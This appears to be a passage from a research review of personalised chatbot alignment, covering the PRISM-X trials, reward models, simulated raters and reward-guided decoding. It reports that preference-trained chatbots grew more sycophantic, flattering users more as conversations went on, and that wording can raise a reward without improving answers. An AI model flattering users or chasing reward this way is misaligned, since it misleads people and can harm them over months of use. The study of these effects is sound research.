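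The existing PRISM dataset could provide an easy first check. If similar answers hide differences in taste, conditioning should help more on PRISM's opening turns than on its later ones, and more on pairs whose answers differ in values than on pairs that differ only in wording. Community Alignment's shared prompts would also help, because at least ten people judged the same four answers to each prompt. If people who pick the traditional answer to one prompt also tend to pick it on others, their preferences differ in stable ways that a better model could learn.

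A full test would show the same people the same prompts with four ordinary answers and with four deliberately different ones, and repeat some of each later. Researchers would then train a pooled and a conditioned reward model on the choices from each set. If conditioning helped only with the different answers, that would mean the ordinary ones had kept people's preferences from showing. If it helped with neither set and people mostly repeated their choices, that would mean the raters had similar tastes on those prompts. If they often changed their minds, the lack of a gain would be little evidence of how similar their tastes are. Even a large gain with the deliberately different answers would reach users only if their chatbot could produce such answers too, because a reward model can make little difference by picking the best of four near-identical replies.

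## Trials in which people judged the personalised models

A gain in pairwise accuracy is useful only if it leads to answers that people like better, but researchers rarely ask the users a model is personalised for. Many have language models or strangers judge instead. In *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, people read a user's profile and picked which of two headlines matched it better. They picked the new method's headline on 40 of 100 items and the older method's on 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

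The best evidence comes from *PRISM-X*. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of PRISM's raters, born in 52 countries, to talk to a chatbot trained on their own earlier judgements and compare it with three others.

### Four chatbots, judged blind

The experiment took place in September 2025, nearly two years after the original study. It compared four chatbots:

- The generic chatbot was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with no further training.
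- The pooled chatbot was the same model after DPO training on all PRISM raters' judgements together.
- The personal chatbot also trained on PRISM, but with P-DPO, which learns a vector for each rater.
- The prompted chatbot received a written profile of the participant. It came in four versions, with either 8 or 70 billion parameters and with either demographic details alone or those details plus a summary of the person's PRISM data by GPT-4o.

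Comparing the personal and pooled chatbots is the fair test of personalisation because they share a base model and a dataset. Neither method uses a separate reward model, so the experiment tests conditioning in the chatbot itself.

Each participant completed four trials, one for each of PRISM's three conversation types and one about emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. In each, they wrote a message, saw replies from all four chatbots without knowing which was which, and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

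| Measure | Personal | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked for the best first answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Estimated chance of ranking above the generic chatbot | 59% | 58% | – | 43% |
| Rating, compared with the generic chatbot | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
| Weekly price, compared with the generic chatbot | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |

People clearly preferred answers from chatbots trained on PRISM, but adding the personal vectors changed little. Of the first choices that went to one of the two trained chatbots, 53% went to the personal one. After the full conversations, the estimated chance that someone would rank the personal chatbot above the pooled one was 51% (95% confidence interval 49% to 53%). People rated the personal chatbot 1.46 points higher, a statistically significant difference, and bid 10 cents more for it, on an average bid of $2.96.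 The differences in bids and first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

The rating gap also depends on how technical failures are handled. About 6.7% of conversations had one, the pooled chatbot had the most, and participants gave very low ratings to a chatbot that failed to reply. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for this statistically. When they instead dropped the failed conversations, the gap between the personal and pooled chatbots fell to 0.9 points. It fell to 0.7 when they dropped every trial with a failure, and to 0.4 when they dropped every participant who had experienced one. The standard error was about 0.7, so none of these gaps is distinguishable from zero. The personal chatbot's lead in first choices did not shrink in this way.

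No chatbot used another participant's vector as a control, so even this small lead may not come from the participant's own tastes.

Asking people whether a chatbot seems personalised to them is not a substitute for this control. In 79% of trials, participants picked the same first answer as their favourite and as the most personalised. They were more likely to judge the pooled chatbot most personalised, though it had no information about them, than the prompted one, which had their profile.

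Kirk and colleagues suggest that the gap may be small because people returned to the same subjects, and the pooled chatbot had already learned what they tended to like on those subjects. Another likely reason is too little data per person. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that PRISM's raters differ consistently in how much they reward features such as length, but that six conversations, the median per person, are too few to estimate one person's preferences well. Personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better pooled model.

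### Why the profiles didn't help

The prompted chatbot scored lower than the generic one, but most of the gap seems to come from the versions built on the larger model. The 70B versions scored 6 points lower than the 8B versions, while the kind of profile changed the score by less than a point. By these estimates, the 8B versions were only about a point below the generic chatbot, which has the same base model, so adding a profile did little harm but brought no measurable benefit.

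One reason may be that people's stated wishes are too abstract to guide an answer. In PRISM, people who said they valued a quality tended to prefer chatbots that others saw as strong on it. But *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that these people didn't favour answers that scored higher on text-based measures of the same quality. Concrete requests were more informative, as people who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave less credit for length. A profile built from such requests might work better than one that lists general values such as factuality and helpfulness.

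Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small open models and did not optimise the prompts. Stronger models probably make better use of a profile, so this result doesn't show that prompting fails in commercial chatbots.

### Length and flattery

Both trained chatbots wrote longer answers, averaging about 355 characters in the first reply compared with 306 for the generic chatbot and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a chatbot was a participant's first choice by 1.57. The next table shows how much of each chatbot's lead over the generic one remains after adjusting for length. An odds ratio of 1 means no lead.

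| Measure | Personal | Personal, adjusted | Pooled | Pooled, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice (odds ratio) | 1.46 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Ranked best (odds ratio) | 1.70 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| Rating (points) | 5.78 | 3.26 | 4.33 | 2.54 |

Kirk and colleagues take the personal chatbot's remaining lead as a sign that personalisation does more than lengthen answers. But the pooled chatbot also keeps a lead in rankings and ratings, so much of the remaining lead isn't due to personalisation. The difference between the two chatbots disappears in the rankings, halves to 0.7 points in the ratings and is unchanged in first choices.

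The adjustment may also remove some real personalisation. If people differ in how much they like long answers, a good personal vector should produce longer answers for those who like them more.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations on scales from 1 to 10 to see what else had changed. Compared with the other two chatbots, the trained ones scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 higher on acting like a friend and 0.46 higher on giving specific answers. Participants' ratings rose by 4.9 points for each scale point of specificity, 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for friendship. Multiplying the figures suggests that more specific answers added about 2.2 points to the trained chatbots' ratings, sycophancy 1.1 and friendship 0.7. This split is only a rough guide because the links between traits and ratings are correlations.

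Sycophancy also built up during conversations. When a chatbot flattered participants, they tended to be more agreeable in their next message, and the chatbot then flattered them more. Kirk and colleagues warn that people may reward such behaviour in a short test even if it harms them over months of use. The comparison combines the personal and pooled chatbots, so it points to preference training in general rather than the personal vectors.

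### Differences between conversations, measures and years

People preferred the trained chatbots to the generic one, and the size of this preference did not differ significantly between the four kinds of conversation. They also preferred the trained chatbots in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a subject that was not in the training data.

However, the experiment could have missed fairly large differences in the effect of personalisation. The estimated rating gap between the personal and pooled chatbots was about −0.3 points in unguided conversations, 1.6 in those about wellbeing, 1.8 for values and 2.7 for controversial subjects. Each estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Personal vectors may matter more where people disagree more, but chance could also produce this pattern.

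The measures of preference agreed only moderately. Participants' ratings and rankings, made within minutes of each other, agreed on the favourite in 68.8% of trials, and their ratings and price bids agreed in 72.3%. But the chatbot they wrote to first, or most, was their stated favourite only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

People's written wishes seemed much more stable. When participants saw the instructions they had written for an AI in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. When invited to edit the text, 47% did, mostly making small changes. Only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50%. Wishes stayed this stable even though the share of participants who used chatbots daily had grown from 5% to 32%. But people may simply have endorsed the text they were shown, and nobody wrote new instructions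 from scratch. Stable wishes also don't imply stable choices, because the two are only loosely connected in PRISM.

Participants were most comfortable with the kinds of personal data that had seemed most useful for prediction. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average acceptability scores were 76 for written instructions, 73 for ratings of answers, 61 for demographic details and 36 for facial expressions or eye movements.

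### How well simulated raters stand in for people

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics, stated values and instructions for an AI. The simulated rater ranked the chatbots after either reading the participant's four conversations or holding its own. The right-hand column shows the paper's rank correlations converted into pairwise agreement, with ties counted as half.

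| Source of the ranking | Names the person's favourite | Puts two chatbots in the person's order |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Simulated rater, own conversations | 32.3% | 55.5% |
| Simulated rater, the person's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 78.5% |

Averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the human results, although these compare only four chatbots. The simulated raters that held their own conversations recovered the correct overall order. Those that read the participants' conversations wrongly ranked the pooled chatbot above the personal one, which is the comparison that tests personalisation.

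The results for individuals are even weaker than they look. Always naming the personal chatbot would give the right answer in roughly a third of trials, about as often as the simulated raters that held their own conversations got it right. The other version of the simulated raters did better, but perhaps because they recognised good answers rather than knew the person.

The simulated raters also introduced errors. When they held the conversations, they ranked the first chatbot in the list best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, while people ranked the chatbot in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. The simulated raters chose safer subjects, such as remote work, while people asked about abortion, immigration and recent news. The simulated raters' messages were also more polished and much more flattering than people's.

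Training may contribute to this. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) finds that training a model towards the answers people prefer, rather than the answers they would give themselves, can make its behaviour less human, even when all the data come from people.

Simulated raters may therefore be good enough to detect a large difference between chatbots, but their ratings are poor evidence that a chatbot suits a particular person. Simulators newer than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, may do better, but they also need to be checked against real people's choices.

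Some tests of personalisation don't check the results with real people. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), language models played users with profiles such as a preference for detailed, expert-level answers, and a judge received the same profile. This can show that a method follows a description, but not that a real person who fits it would like the result.

Simulated choices can also be mistaken for human ones. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* that Shenfeld and colleagues tested their reward factorisation method on a version of PRISM whose preferences came from GPT-4o-mini, which simulated 50 people for each pair of answers. When Rezk and colleagues adapted the method and trained it on PRISM's human choices, it was 62.7% accurate for unseen raters, compared with 64.5% for a pooled model.

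### From accurate reward models to better answers

Even an accurate personal reward model may not improve a chatbot's answers. Training a separate chatbot for every user would be too expensive, so Rezk and colleagues studied reward-guided decoding, in which one chatbot serves everyone and a personal reward model influences each word. At each step, the system takes the chatbot's most likely next tokens and picks the token v with the highest value of

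log π(v | prompt and text so far) + λ · r_i(prompt, text so far and v).

Here π is the probability the chatbot gives to the token, r_i is the reward model for rater i, and λ sets the weight of the reward. The reward model has to score unfinished sentences, which is difficult because it is usually trained on complete answers.

Rezk and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called policy accuracy. For each pair of existing answers, they add up the combined score over all the tokens in each answer, then count how often the rater's chosen answer has the higher total. This is the same combined score that guides the writing, whereas ordinary accuracy uses the reward model alone.

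Ordinary accuracy and policy accuracy were only weakly related. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe had an ordinary accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%. A method that trains a small network for each rater had an ordinary accuracy of 77%, but its policy accuracy was only 50% to 55%. The chatbot's own probabilities, with no reward model, scored 62% to 65%. Across methods, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the chatbot.

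On PRISM the correlation was 0.17 to 0.29, but this result is less reliable because Rezk and colleagues saved computing time by using one test pair from each of 139 raters. That gives a margin of error of about 8 points. The pooled model's ordinary accuracy was 78% on this small set, compared with 64.5% on the full test set.

Policy accuracy is measured on existing answers. To test what a chatbot writes, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, where the chatbot writes a title for a researcher's paper from its abstract. In each training pair, the chosen answer is a title the researcher wrote and the rejected one is the title of a similar paper. Rezk and colleagues compared the generated titles with the real ones using ROUGE-1, which measures shared words and is shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

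| Method | Reward model accuracy | 0.5B chatbot | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information or reward | – | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 35.1 | 38.6 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| Random past examples in the prompt | – | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
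| Similar past examples in the prompt | – | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

The pooled model was 19 points more accurate than LoRe, but the two models' titles scored the same. A version of LoRe that alternates between training the shared components and the personal weights matched the pooled model's accuracy but produced worse titles. Its results varied widely between training runs.

The identical scores suggest another explanation, that the rewards hardly affected the wording. The small lead over the unguided chatbot would then come from the decoding procedure. If so, the experiment shows that this way of using a reward model fails, but it is little evidence of whether a better reward model would help if it had more influence.

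Putting a researcher's past examples in the prompt was the best method for the two larger chatbots. The 7B chatbot scored 2.9 points higher with examples from similar papers than with the best reward model. Rezk and colleagues recommend this simple approach for models with at least 3 billion parameters. The two smaller chatbots did better with reward guidance, probably because they were less able to learn from examples. As with LLM judges, some of the benefit of prompting with a researcher's own examples could come from seeing any examples of the task.

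This result is compatible with the failure of the prompted chatbot in *PRISM-X* because the tasks differ. Pref-LaMP gives the chatbot samples of a person's writing and rewards it for writing what that person wrote, while *PRISM-X* gave it a profile and asked whether the person liked the answer. A researcher might prefer a chatbot's paper title to their own. Even when a chatbot writes on their behalf, people don't always want it to sound like them. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), people generally preferred workplace replies that matched their own style, but some found these too enthusiastic and chose generic wording as safer.

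Rezk and colleagues also show that a reward model can appear to work when it doesn't. The pooled model rated the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although the guided titles were barely closer to the real ones. A chatbot's wording can raise the reward without improving the answer, so the reward model that guides the writing shouldn't also be used to judge it.

Ma and colleagues looked for the same gap in two other uses of a reward model, best-of-16 sampling and reinforcement learning. They ranked six reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the resulting answers, then compared the rankings using a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top places. The correlations were 0.02 and 0.09 for accuracy on the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench, and 0.34 and 0.48 for accuracy on their own benchmark. Six models are too few to show that either benchmark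 predicts answer quality. The comparison also favours their own benchmark, because an LLM judge scored the answers against the same user rubrics that defined the benchmark's correct choices.

Choosing among finished answers may work better than guiding each word. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) had a chatbot write up to 64 answers to each prompt and used a personalised model to pick one. On all nine datasets, the personalised model's picks overlapped more with the reference text than those of four general reward models, by 1 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. Its picks also improved as the number of candidates grew. Guiding a single answer word by word usually did no better than picking the best of four. But the general reward models are a weak baseline because they had not been trained on the same data.
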